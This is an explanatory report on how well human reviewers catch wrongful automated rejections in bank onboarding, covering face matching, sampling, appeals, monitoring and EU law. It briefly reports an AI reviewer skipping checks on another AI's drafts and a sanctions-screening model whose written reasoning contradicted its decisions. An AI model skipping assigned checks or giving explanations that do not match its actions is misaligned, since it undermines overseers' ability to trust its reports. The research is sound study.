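The professionals followed the two models equally often, but followed neither very closely. Even when a model graded one candidate two points above the other, they picked the higher-graded candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better than a person.

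Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those advised by the biased model discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

So a bank can't judge its reviewers by how often they disagree with the software. Reviewers who overturn a third of its rejections may be approving honest applicants, but they may also be approving forgers about as often. The study also gives little reason to think a general warning about a system's weaknesses would help. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions were right.

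### Errors that rarely turn up

People are more likely to miss things that they seldom encounter. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

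People checking identities seem to miss a larger share of mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people comparing pairs of faces missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* lists two other studies that found no significant difference in performance.

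These experiments made impostors rare, as they are at a border. Among rejected applicants, either impostors or legitimate people could be rare, depending on how accurate the system is. In the example of 10,000 applications, 297 of the 387 rejected people were legitimate, so a reviewer would mostly see legitimate applicants. With a more accurate system, she might see 19 forgeries for every genuine document. She would then get used to confirming rejections and miss the rare genuine document. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, supports this. Participants made more errors on pairs showing the same person when these made up only 20% of all pairs.

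How well a reviewer catches wrongful rejections may depend more on what share of flagged applicants she believes are honest than on the true share. Like the bank, she rarely learns which rejected applicants were honest. A reviewer who sees "suspected fraudulent account" on her screen all day could reasonably come to think that nearly all of the accounts are fraudulent.

Replacing the person with a second AI model doesn't remove this problem. In a test on company accounts, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review drafts by another AI. According to the instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error (27 minutes out of 600). When the stated error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three cases out of four. At that rate, a full check would have taken more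 time than it saved. But if a bank counts only its own losses and ignores the harm a refusal does to the applicant, the same calculation will justify skipping checks that the applicant needs.

### Comparing a face with a passport

The best evidence on trained staff comes from passport offices. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested officers in Sydney who averaged more than eight years' experience.

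| Test | Officers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live person against a photo a few days old | 30 | Rejected 6% of valid photos and accepted 14% of fraudulent ones |
| New photo against one taken two years earlier or from a current official ID | 27, with 38 students for comparison | Officers and students together rejected about 29% of genuine pairs and accepted about 11% of false ones |
| Standard face-matching test | 30 | 79.2% correct, against 81.3% for the general population |

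The second result is the most worrying for a wrongly rejected applicant. Identity documents last for years, and people's appearance changes in that time. This test used a mix of two-year-old photos and official ID photos of unknown age. Across both groups, officers and students judged more than a quarter of genuine pairs to show different people.

Years of service made no difference to accuracy in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. Almost all the officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, but it doesn't seem to have helped. Individuals differed widely, with some scoring 100% and others below 70% on tests where guessing would get 50%. The researchers recommend choosing staff for their ability to match faces. Other studies have found slightly better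 results for passport officers, and Mueller and colleagues mention one in which German officers did better than novices.

Checking a list of possible matches is even harder. Face recognition software can search a database and return several candidates, and an employee then decides whether any of them is the person in the new photo. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained people got more than half of these decisions wrong. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better.

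Mueller and colleagues had Londoners compare 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatches, first alone and then with the answer of a program that got every pair right. The researchers had told participants that the program was more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Participants were more accurate with the program's help, but nobody got every pair right, because they kept overruling it.

One group of 54 people saw the program's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. But the group that saw only a verdict leaned more towards "match" and was too confident about the pairs for which the program's result was least certain. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing reviewers the score.

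Showing reviewers the score makes sense for face matching, where a score near the threshold is a warning. It would not help with the misread bill, and a high legibility score might even discourage the reviewer from looking at it.

Human review is probably more useful for documents than for faces. The best face-matching systems in the US government's tests failed on far fewer genuine pairs than the Sydney officers did, so asking an employee to look at the same two photographs again may add errors. A new photograph or a video call would give the employee information the software didn't have. With documents, someone who is used to European bills can see at once that a program has swapped the day and the month. No comparable experiment seems to exist on how accurately trained staff judge whether an unfamiliar bill or licence is genuine.

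Working conditions also affect face matching. *Understanding face matching*, a review of the research, reports that people miss more mismatches in long sessions, under time pressure and when they are short of sleep. In long sessions, they still recognise genuine pairs about as well as before. Tired staff may therefore err mostly by accepting impostors. When they review cases the software has already rejected, however, fatigue could lead them to reject genuine people, because rejection is the easier answer.

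### Who gets the blame

If a reviewer approves a fraudster and the money disappears, an investigator opens the file and finds her name on it, whereas if she confirms a wrongful rejection, the applicant goes to another bank and probably nobody opens the file again.

A little algebra shows how this could affect her decisions. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant is a fraudster, *F* the cost of approving a fraudster and *W* the cost of refusing an honest person. Approving is the better choice if *pF* < (1 − *p*)*W*, which means if

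*p* < *W* / (*W* + *F*).

Suppose a bank loses €2,000 on each fraudster it approves and €200 on each good customer it turns away. It should approve anyone whose chance of being a fraudster is below about 9%. But if the reviewer feels that approving a fraudster would be 100 times as bad for her as confirming a wrongful rejection, her own threshold is about 1%. Even if she is careful and honest, she will then refuse an applicant who she thinks is 95% likely to be genuine, although the bank would gain on average by approving him.

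No published experiment appears to measure how strongly this asymmetry affects people who review rejected applicants. Evidence from related experiments is mixed. Mueller and colleagues did not reward or penalise participants for their decisions, and suggest that officials who know the consequences of missing a false ID might be less inclined to answer "match". In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for finding rare targets improved detection, although target frequency had a stronger effect. Beck and colleagues promised a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, but it made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was so small.

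Incentives can't make up for a lack of ability. *A grey area* cites an experiment by Kemp and colleagues in which experienced cashiers had a financial reason to spot false identity cards but still accepted about 35% of them.

Some bankers see misaligned incentives as a problem. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey in which Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safeguards. Automation bias came first, at 34%, and misaligned incentives second, at 27%. The survey measured opinions about risk, not how many decisions incentives change.

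A bank could measure the effect by giving two groups of reviewers the same past files. It would tell one group that auditors will check only the applicants they approve, and the other that auditors will also check the applicants they refuse. If the second group overturns more wrongful rejections without accepting more forgeries, fear of blame was part of the problem.

### Does weak review do harm?

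Some critics think that requiring human review can be worse than useless. In a well-known 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the technology policy researcher Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do the job that oversight policies assign to them, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm. Green writes about governments, but his argument could also apply to a bank.

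Suppose the reviewer confirms the rejection of the November bill because her screen shows March. The file now shows that the software rejected the applicant and that a trained employee agreed. Both decisions rest on the same misreading, but they look independent to an employee who handles a later complaint. If the error is discovered, the bank can say that its reviewer should have caught it. Atilio Andrade's first bank relied on the reassurance that worries Green when it told reporters that a person always had the final say.

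In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) wants human oversight of AI only where it has been shown to prevent harm. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, makes a similar demand. It describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also gives examples of successful oversight, such as child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

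The main objection to these experiments is that many tested badly designed review or people with no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Five of the nine that did used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Where experts did realistic work, the evidence of bias was much weaker. Dratsch's radiologists are an exception, because they showed bias when reading mammograms, which is part of their normal work.

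Better tools can help too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether debt collectors' court papers met the legal requirements. With an AI assistant that gave citations for its answers, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address, a detail that banks also check. People could use the citations to verify the assistant's answers, which they can't do when a screen shows only "fail".

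The reply is a convincing defence of good review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, also notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and a firm can change all of these to some extent. But a bank that shows its staff a verdict without the document can't use that defence, so Walter's demand for proof is reasonable. It shouldn't become an excuse to remove the reviewer and change nothing else, because the software's rejections would then stand.

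Even fairly good review can delay the repair of a fault by reducing the complaints that would reveal it. If reviewers correct 31 of the 40 wrongful rejections that the date error causes each month, only nine people remain to complain. At the 2% complaint rate assumed earlier, the third complaint would arrive after more than 16 months instead of just under four. The bank can avoid this delay by counting the decisions its reviewers overturn and looking for a supplier or date format that keeps coming up, rather than leaving each correction in its own file.

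### Rotation and planted errors

An American Banker article describes several remedies for reviewers' inattention. Patrick Hall, of George Washington University's business school, warns that "your brain will tune out" if you never find anything wrong, and recommends giving reviewers real responsibility for the result. Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests rotating the work between teams, naming an "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors that others missed, and occasionally bringing in outside specialists. Coney also suggests planting errors in the AI's output, recording who catches them and sharing the results anonymously. The article reports no trial of these measures in a bank.

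Planted errors have the most research behind them. Airports already use them. Software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener it was a test right after they spot it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied the method with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students after each one whether they had found it, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

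In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and for some of them every planted display contained the same letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that the planted items drew people's gaze towards similar shapes. A further experiment suggested that the method works mainly because people come to expect more targets, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

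A bank's choice of test cases therefore matters a great deal. If it plants only forged passports, its reviewers will probably get better at spotting them, but may also become more willing to confirm rejections. To help honest applicants, it has to plant genuine documents that the software seems to have rejected by mistake, such as a recent bill whose day and month it swapped. The bank can only plant mistakes that someone has thought of, so planted cases are a poor defence against unforeseen faults.

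Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. At a bank, the equivalent false alarm would be a reviewer approving a forged document because she has come to expect software errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases raised detection no more than having a second person read each scan.

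Even if planted cases didn't make reviewers more attentive, they would let the bank measure how often reviewers catch the machine's errors. The bank can't measure this from ordinary work, where it doesn't know the right answers in advance. If reviewers approve six of 20 planted genuine bills, that suggests they miss most errors of this kind, though with so few cases the true share they catch could be anywhere from about 12 to 54%.

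The evidence for rotating reviewers is weaker. The decline in face matching over long sessions is a reason to give people breaks or a change of task, but it doesn't show that swapping teams every month would help. Rotation could also make a systematic error harder to notice. One reviewer who handled every bill from that supplier would see all 40 misread bills, while ten reviewers sharing them equally would each see four in a month, scattered among other cases, and might put them down to chance.

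## Where in the process should people be placed?

Reviewers can catch errors only in the files they see, and they miss some of those, so a bank with limited staff has to choose which files to give them. It can have a person decide every rejection, or let the software settle cases where its confidence score is high and pass the others to a person. Other options are to have someone re-examine a random sample of the automated rejections, let rejected applicants appeal to a person, or monitor rejection rates by document type, country and software version and investigate any that look too high.

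The table applies each design to the same invented month, with 10,000 applications and 387 rejections. Of those rejections, 297 are wrongful, including 40 that happen because the software misreads the day-first dates on one supplier's bills. Each file takes a reviewer ten minutes.

| Design | Files opened in a month | Hours | Misread dates among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every rejection | 387 | 65 | 40 |
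| Low-confidence cases go to a person | 500 | 83 | 0 |
| Random sample of rejections | 29 | 5 | 3 on average |
| Appeal to a person, if a tenth of rejected applicants appeal | 39 | 6 | 4 on average |
| Monitoring, then ten files from the supplier that stands out | 10 | 2 | 9 on average |

The last column counts the misread bills that reach a reviewer, who still has to recognise them.

### A person behind every rejection

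Only this design has a person review every rejection before it takes effect. At the rates of 31% and 77% taken earlier from Beck and colleagues, reviewers would overturn the rejections of 12 to 31 of the 40 applicants with misread bills.

Reviewers would also let in some fraudulent applicants. If they wrongly approve 10% of the 90 the software rejected, nine more get accounts, nearly doubling the ten the software missed. Honest applicants also have to wait for an answer that would otherwise take seconds.

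Lonkar argues that having a reviewer proves nothing by itself and that a firm should count four results separately: machine errors the reviewer corrects, machine errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer changes to wrong ones, and cases that remain unclear.

### Confidence scores and the automation trade-off

Two numbers describe a system that decides some cases and leaves the rest to people. *Coverage* is the share of cases it decides automatically. *Selective risk* is the average loss among those cases, which is simply their error rate if every error counts the same. For a confidence score *c* and a minimum score *t*, Lonkar writes them as

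coverage(*t*) = P(*c* ≥ *t*) and selective risk(*t*) = E[loss | *c* ≥ *t*].

Raising the minimum score for automated decisions sends more cases to people and normally lowers the error rate among the cases that remain automated. A bank that reports only that error rate, or only the share of cases automated, can make almost any system look good. For example, an error rate of 0.1% is unimpressive if the software decides only the easiest tenth of the cases.

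In the invented month, the software makes 297 wrongful rejections and accepts ten frauds, for a total of 307 mistakes. Suppose the bank tries several minimum scores.

| Minimum score | Decided automatically | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 307 | 3.1% |
| 0.80 | 9,500 | 170 | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 70 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 42 | 1.1% |

As the bank raises the minimum score, the error rate among automated files falls at first and then rises. All 40 misread dates score above 0.99 because the software recognized every digit, so they stay in the automated group however far the bank raises the minimum. At a minimum of 0.99, staff would spend 1,000 hours reviewing 6,000 files, none of which would contain a misread date. Lonkar notes that, in general, coverage can only fall as the minimum score rises, while selective risk may rise or fall.

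Lonkar also works out when review is worth its cost. Suppose the software has read a field correctly with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, a review costs *c* (now a sum of money, not a score), and the field is still wrong after review with probability *r*. Accepting the reading costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

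In this example, the reviewer's accuracy affects which fields a bank should review far more than the size of the loss does. If a wrong field causes a loss of €200, a review costs €5 and the reviewer leaves 10% of fields wrong, the bank should review any field with less than an 87.5% chance of being right. Raising the loss to €1,000 raises that threshold only to 89.5%. If the loss stays at €200 but the reviewer leaves 69% of fields wrong, the threshold drops to 28.5%.

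The rule depends on the true probability, but a bank has only the software's score. A program that reads dates month-first might give its reading of the bill dated 03/11/2026 a score of 0.99 when the chance that it is right is zero. Lonkar therefore wants firms to check scores against results for the decision the scores will be used to make.

For this fault, ambiguity is a much better trigger for human review than low confidence. Before rejecting a bill because of its date, the program could swap the day and the month and send the bill to a person if it would then pass. In the earlier example from 4 December, this check would have caught all 28 dates that led to wrongful rejections and sent few other bills to staff. But only someone who has already thought of swapped dates would write such a rule, and the next fault will probably involve something else.

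### Separate limits for critical fields

A bank also has to decide which software may settle cases on its own. Suppose one system reads nine of ten fields perfectly but always gets the tenth, the date, wrong, while another reads all ten fields with 85% accuracy. The first has the higher average accuracy, 90%, but would be useless for checking whether a bill is recent.

Lonkar proposes a separate maximum error rate for each critical field, so that accuracy on other fields can't make up for exceeding it. Which fields are critical depends on the use. An issue date may hardly matter in a search index, but it can determine whether someone gets a bank account. The firm has to set the limits before it sees the test results and compare them with the upper end of the uncertainty range for the error rate, not with the measured rate itself.

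Small tests are therefore weak evidence of very low error rates, as with the 30 error-free bills mentioned earlier. After *n* independent cases without an error, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

To show that dates are wrong less than once in 1,000 times, a bank would need 2,995 dates without a single mistake.

The framework is theoretical. Lonkar tested no software or reviewers, and the worked examples are invented. Its most useful feature for onboarding may be that it allows partial automation. For example, a bank could let software accept recent bills without a person, but not reject old ones until its date-reading has passed a separate test.

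### What a random sample can find

A sample with no wrongful rejections must include at least 29 files to show that fewer than 10% of all rejections are wrongful. A sample of 29 is also enough to find the date error in most months. The chance that the first file drawn is not one of the 40 with a misread date is 347 out of 387, the chance that the second isn't either is 346 out of 386, and so on. Multiplying these 29 fractions gives about 3.7%, so the sample has about a 96% chance of containing at least one misread date. A single odd bill looks like an accident, but the sample has an 83% chance of containing at least two.

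The reviewer must still recognise a misread date when she sees one. If she spots 77% of them, she has about a 92% chance of finding at least one in the month's sample. If she spots only 31%, the chance is about 62%, but even at that rate she would very probably find one within three months. In the earlier example, in which 2% of these applicants complained, the third complaint took almost four months to arrive.

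Smaller faults are harder to find this way. If a fault causes four of the 387 rejections, a sample of 29 has a 27% chance of including at least one of them. The bank would have to open 204 files, more than half of the rejections, to raise that chance to 95%. With monthly samples of 29, the chance reaches 98% over a year, but by then the reviewer may have seen only one or two cases, months apart.

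The sample also lets the bank estimate what share of its rejections are wrongful. Its ordinary records can't show this, because nobody normally learns whether a rejected applicant was legitimate. Suppose reviewers conclude that 22 of the 29 applicants were legitimate. Then between 58 and 88% of the month's rejections were probably wrongful. The range is wide, but without the sample the bank couldn't rule out a rate of zero.

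Sampling doesn't help the other 358 people. They stay rejected unless the bank uses what it learned from the 29 to go back and find them.

### Why sample the cases nobody else will see?

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, argues that a bank should draw its review sample from the alerts a model closes, not from those it passes to an investigator. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, preregistered the study's hypotheses and analysis before running any model on its data.

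The test checked 12,200 invented customers against public UK and EU sanctions lists, which had 7,103 entries. Of the customers, 1,200 were people on the lists, with their names spelled as a Turkish bank might record them, and half of these had birth dates that differed slightly from the listed ones. The other 11,000 were innocent, though some shared a listed person's name or birth date. An ordinary name search raised the alerts. Three open language models, which a bank can run on its own computers, then either discounted each alert (closed it as a false match) or escalated it. Their instructions allowed them to discount an alert only if the birth date conflicted with every listed date or the name was really a different name. A swapped day and month did not count as a conflict.

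The models escalated fewer innocent customers than a fixed rule that applied the date part of the policy did. Of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, the rule escalated 298, DeepSeek 206, Qwen 86 and Gemma 7.

The models also discounted alerts for 1.5 to 2.2% of the people who really were on the lists and whom the search had found. To pass the preregistered safety test, a model's miss rate could be at most two percentage points worse than the rule's, and all three models passed. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed people too, which should have been impossible, and traced this to a bug in the program that generated the customers. The bug had given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted under the policy. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6 to 2.2%, and the uncertainty was too large to show that any model met the two-point limit.

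The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek made 20 of its 21 remaining mistakes on customers with small date differences, mostly because it treated those differences as conflicts. In sanctions screening, this mistake lets a listed person through. It could also get an honest applicant rejected if the model compared a passport with a driving licence whose day and month had been swapped. Qwen discounted 17 of the 24 people it missed even though its own written assessment pointed to escalation. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it. A simple program that compares the assessment with the decision would catch such contradictions at almost no cost.

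Huyut argues for sampling discounted alerts because nobody would otherwise look at them, whereas an investigator reviews each escalated alert and has a good chance of catching a mistake. Huyut's concern is listed people who slip through, but the same reasoning applies to wrongful rejections. At onboarding, the bank keeps monitoring the customers it accepts, but an automated rejection closes the file, so the sample should come from the rejections.

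The bank's review sample should probably also include people whose cases never reached a decision. The name search in Huyut's test found only 69% of the listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, so nearly a third of them produced no alert for a model or analyst to judge. Similarly, an applicant may give up during onboarding after three failed photographs, and a sample of only final rejections would miss her.

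Huyut suggests leaving dates to a fixed rule and names to a model, because the rule compared dates perfectly and the models got about 98% of them right. A bank should think carefully before doing this, since the study did not test the combination and its dates were clean data. On a photographed bill, a date such as 03/11/2026 has to be interpreted first, and in the example a fixed rule got this wrong. The study was also limited to synthetic customers and to moderate-sized models with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models may do better.

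### Appeals from people who know the answer

The applicant knows when her electricity bill arrived. In an appeal, she can tell the reviewer, who then doesn't have to spot the swapped date unaided. For the people who use it, an appeal may therefore work better than a second review of the same file without the applicant's input.

Most people probably won't appeal, just as few complain. Those who do also differ from those who don't. They may be more confident in the bank's language or have no other bank to go to, and a forger with a lot to gain may be more persistent than either group. So a bank can't estimate its error rate from the share of appeals that succeed.

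If the refusal message states that the bill must be less than three months old and that the bank's software recorded its date as 11 March 2026, she can see the mistake at once. Better still, the app could show her the recorded date before any decision and let her mark it as wrong. Her correction could send the file to a person, but it shouldn't override the document, since anyone with an old bill could then claim it was new. A forger learns little from seeing the recorded date, because he already knows what date he printed. The bank has a better reason to stay vague when it suspects someone has altered a document, since a detailed explanation could show a forger which features to improve.

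From July 2027, new EU rules will let bank customers obtain an explanation of certain automated decisions and challenge them, as Huyut notes. Banks there will then have less choice about whether to offer appeals.

### Counting rejections by group

Monitoring doesn't need a reviewer until something looks unusual. In the 4 December example, the software rejected 30% of the supplier's customers, so 40 misread bills in a month would mean about 133 applicants submitted bills from that supplier. With about three more rejections for other reasons, the bank turns away 32% of this group, compared with 3.5% of everyone else. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A reviewer who opens ten of the 43 rejected files will find about nine with the same fault.

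The result depends on how finely the bank divides its figures. If it counts only by document type, and 4,000 applicants sent a utility bill that month, the rejection rate for utility bills is 4.4%, which an analyst might notice only by looking carefully. If it counts by country, the problem may not show up at all, because a bank that operates in one country has nearly all its applicants in one row.

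Tracking rejections in smaller groups produces false alarms. If a supplier has ten customers among a month's applicants and the usual rejection rate is 3.5%, the chance of three or more rejections is about 0.4%. But a bank that tracks 500 suppliers of that size will see about two such cases every month by chance.

Recording the software version helps to find the cause. If the supplier's rejection rate jumped from 3.5 to 32% on the day of an update, an engineer would know to check what the update changed. The whole chain needs a version number because, as Lonkar points out, a change to the image cleaning, the instructions given to the model, the date conversion or the threshold can alter the outcome as much as a change to the model. Lonkar also recommends starting a new system in "shadow mode", in which it processes real documents without affecting any decision. For onboarding, a bank could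 do this with every update and list the applicants whom the old version accepts but the new one would reject. Forty bills from the same supplier would stand out on that list before the bank had turned anyone away.

A high rejection rate for one supplier's bills doesn't prove that the software is wrong, because a gang may have got hold of a good template for forging them. Lonkar would sensibly treat a high rate as a reason to sample the files, not as a measurement of accuracy. Monitoring also misses errors when the bank doesn't record the feature that causes them. A dashboard of countries and document types would have shown nothing unusual about the system that declined Ms C because her document said "Ms" and her form said "Mrs".

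### Putting corrections back into the system

Suppose a reviewer approves the applicant with the November bill. If the correction stays in that one file, the software will reject the next such bill in the same way. Lonkar wants the record to include what the reviewer did, when, and the coded reason, along with the software versions that produced the reading. An engineer can search for a reason like "day and month swapped", but "approved after review" doesn't identify the error.

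The engineer should then repair the date conversion itself, rather than just change how the program handles this one supplier's bills. The repair should also be tested on month-first bills, because a program that reads every date day-first would wrongly reject other applicants instead. The bank should also run the repaired software on the rejections it still has on file and contact the people who now pass. Otherwise the repair would help only future applicants, and not the 40 a month whom the bank has already turned away.

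A quicker fix is to tell the system never to reject this supplier's bills for their age. That would stop the complaints that afternoon, but anyone could then use a two-year-old bill from that supplier as proof of address, and the exception might well stay in place after the original fault is fixed.

A similar problem contributed to one of the largest penalties in the history of American bank supervision. On 13 October 2026, three US authorities announced action against Bank of America for failures in its controls against money laundering and sanctions breaches. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, imposed a penalty of $1.2 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed one of $750 million, but FinCEN will credit that payment against its own penalty, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties*.

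Crowley and Priamursky (2026), two lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, review the regulators' orders in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*. In their account, the bank's system automatically released a payment whenever its alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive. One analyst's clearance could thus apply to every later match, with no written explanation and no further human decision. If the analyst had been wrong, the system would repeat the mistake indefinitely.

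This failure let risk through, so it is not a case of wrongful rejection. It may not involve AI either, since Crowley and Priamursky say that the bank's systems followed fixed rules and that it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all. They add that if a tool with readable logic can fail for nearly seven years, a tool whose reasoning is harder to check is riskier still. This is plausible, but the case cannot establish it.

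The mechanism could harm honest applicants just as easily. If a reviewer wrongly confirms the rejection of the November bill and the system reuses her decision for similar bills, nobody will look at those bills again. A reusable decision should cover as few cases as possible, carry a written reason and expire after a fixed period. Someone other than the original reviewer should approve it. Crowley and Priamursky recommend that legal, compliance, technology and operations staff decide together which alerts a system may clear by itself.

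The orders also describe what can happen when a bank limits its checks to what its staff can handle. FinCEN found that management had focused on resources rather than on fixing problems, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). The bank's validation reports had repeatedly identified problems with its risk weights, yet it presented a 2021 recalibration as "case load reduction". When it finally lowered its thresholds for investigation, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and need about 750 more staff. Crowley and Priamursky cite the OCC's finding that between 2019 and 2023, 18 to 44% of the suspicious activity captured by the system never reached an investigator. In 2024, about 200,000 alerts had nobody assigned. That December, the OCC (2024) ordered the bank to correct deficiencies, and IBTimes UK reports that the failures to escalate were still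 occurring more than a year later.

An onboarding team could save work in the same way, by lowering the confidence score below which cases go to a person. The bank would probably hear even less about the extra mistakes, because some would be rejections of people who simply go elsewhere.

According to Legal 500, if a high share of a bank's cases start with an outside inquiry, such as a subpoena, the bank should take this as a warning that its own monitoring is deficient. By the same reasoning, a bank that learns of most of its wrongful rejections from complaints should doubt its sampling and dashboards, even if it handles every complaint well.

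### Does better AI remove the need for review?

McKinsey's October 2026 report on agents in financial crime work puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent and the tokens the model processes at 20 to 25%, according to The Tribune. These shares are for a customer service task in banking and could be quite different for onboarding. If they did apply to onboarding, halving the human checks would cut the variable cost by more than a third. McKinsey lists checking a sample of outputs instead of every one among the measures that could together cut costs by more than half.

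In an earlier article, McKinsey recommended using people only for the most complex exceptions, typically fewer than 15 to 20% of cases, and estimated that one person could supervise 20 or more AI agents. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, so it has an interest in making them look attractive. It claims that productivity has roughly doubled, with quality as good or better, but CafeF reports that this claim comes mainly from McKinsey's own work at European banks in 2025 and 2026.

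Replacing reviewers with more agents may also save a bank less than it appears to, because the agents add their own costs. ANI's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports McKinsey's estimate that, in investigations of existing customers' payments, 30 to 50% of a network of agents may have to work on quality assurance and traceability. Bautzer's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports that, according to another McKinsey review, spending on tokens could reach 20% of banks' total labour costs.

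There are arguments for less review besides cost. Reviewers make mistakes and cause delay, and requiring a person to look at everything achieves nothing if no person is available, as with the 200,000 alerts at Bank of America. Better software strengthens the case for less review. Suppose reviewers overturn half of the wrongful rejections they see and wrongly approve 10% of the fraudsters, each honest customer is worth €200, each fraudster costs €2,000 and a review costs €5. In the invented month, where 77% of rejected applicants are legitimate, reviewing every rejection gains the bank about €25 per file. If a better model cuts the wrongful rejections from 297 to 60 and catches the same 90 fraudsters, only 40% of rejected applicants are legitimate. The same review then loses the bank about €85 per file, because reviewers let in fraudsters whom the software had correctly stopped.

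That is a serious objection to having a person decide every rejection, but it depends on counting only the bank's losses. With the better model, review breaks even if a wrongful rejection does €625 of total harm, including harm to the applicant. Someone who can't get her wages paid into an account could easily suffer that much. The result also depends on reviewers approving one fraudster in ten, and a bank can lower that rate by giving them the original image and enough time.

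Firms that sell human work have their own interest in the argument. KPMG's *scaling agentic ai in financial compliance* presents human oversight as the anchor of AI in financial crime work, and KPMG sells managed services in which it runs such operations for clients. McKinsey doesn't propose removing people altogether. It warns that checking less often in a regulated function is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency. Its October report quotes Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer, as saying that "all judgments remain with our team", but this describes a policy and isn't evidence of how well the team judges.

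Better models will probably reduce random errors the most. McKinsey's figures show 72 to 100% consistency, so a bank could also reject an applicant only if several runs agree and send the rest to a person. Neither step helps with a program that always reads dates month-first. As random errors disappear, consistent errors like this make up a larger share of those that remain. If the better model still misreads the 40 bills, they account for two-thirds of its 60 wrongful rejections.

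The misread bills are also much easier to find when there are 150 rejections in the month instead of 387. A random sample of ten files then has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, which previously required a sample of 29. A reviewer can check ten files in less than two hours.

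## What does the law require when a machine rejects a customer?

From 10 July 2027, a bank in the European Union may refuse a customer on the basis of an automated check only if a person plays a meaningful part in the decision. This rule is in Article 76(5) of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624). According to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the Regulation entered into force on 9 July 2024 but generally applies only from July 2027. It will bind banks directly, so member states don't have to pass their own laws.

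The software misread the date on the applicant's electricity bill as 11 March instead of 3 November. She applied on 4 December 2026, seven months too early for the new rule to cover her. In an EU country, she would have to rely mainly on data protection law. In Britain, she could use a looser version of that law and complain to an ombudsman. In the United States, she might not even have a right to be told why she was rejected.

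### The European rule from July 2027

Article 76(5) allows banks and other regulated firms to use automated processes, including AI, for decisions about customers on three conditions. The software may use only data the firm obtained through its due diligence checks. Any decision to accept or refuse a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on them, requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspected crime.

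The human intervention requirement covers acceptances as well as refusals. Read literally, it rules out a 19-second review like the one in Sumsub's sample response unless a person takes part. Many banks let software accept straightforward applicants by itself, so they may have to change how they handle acceptances too.

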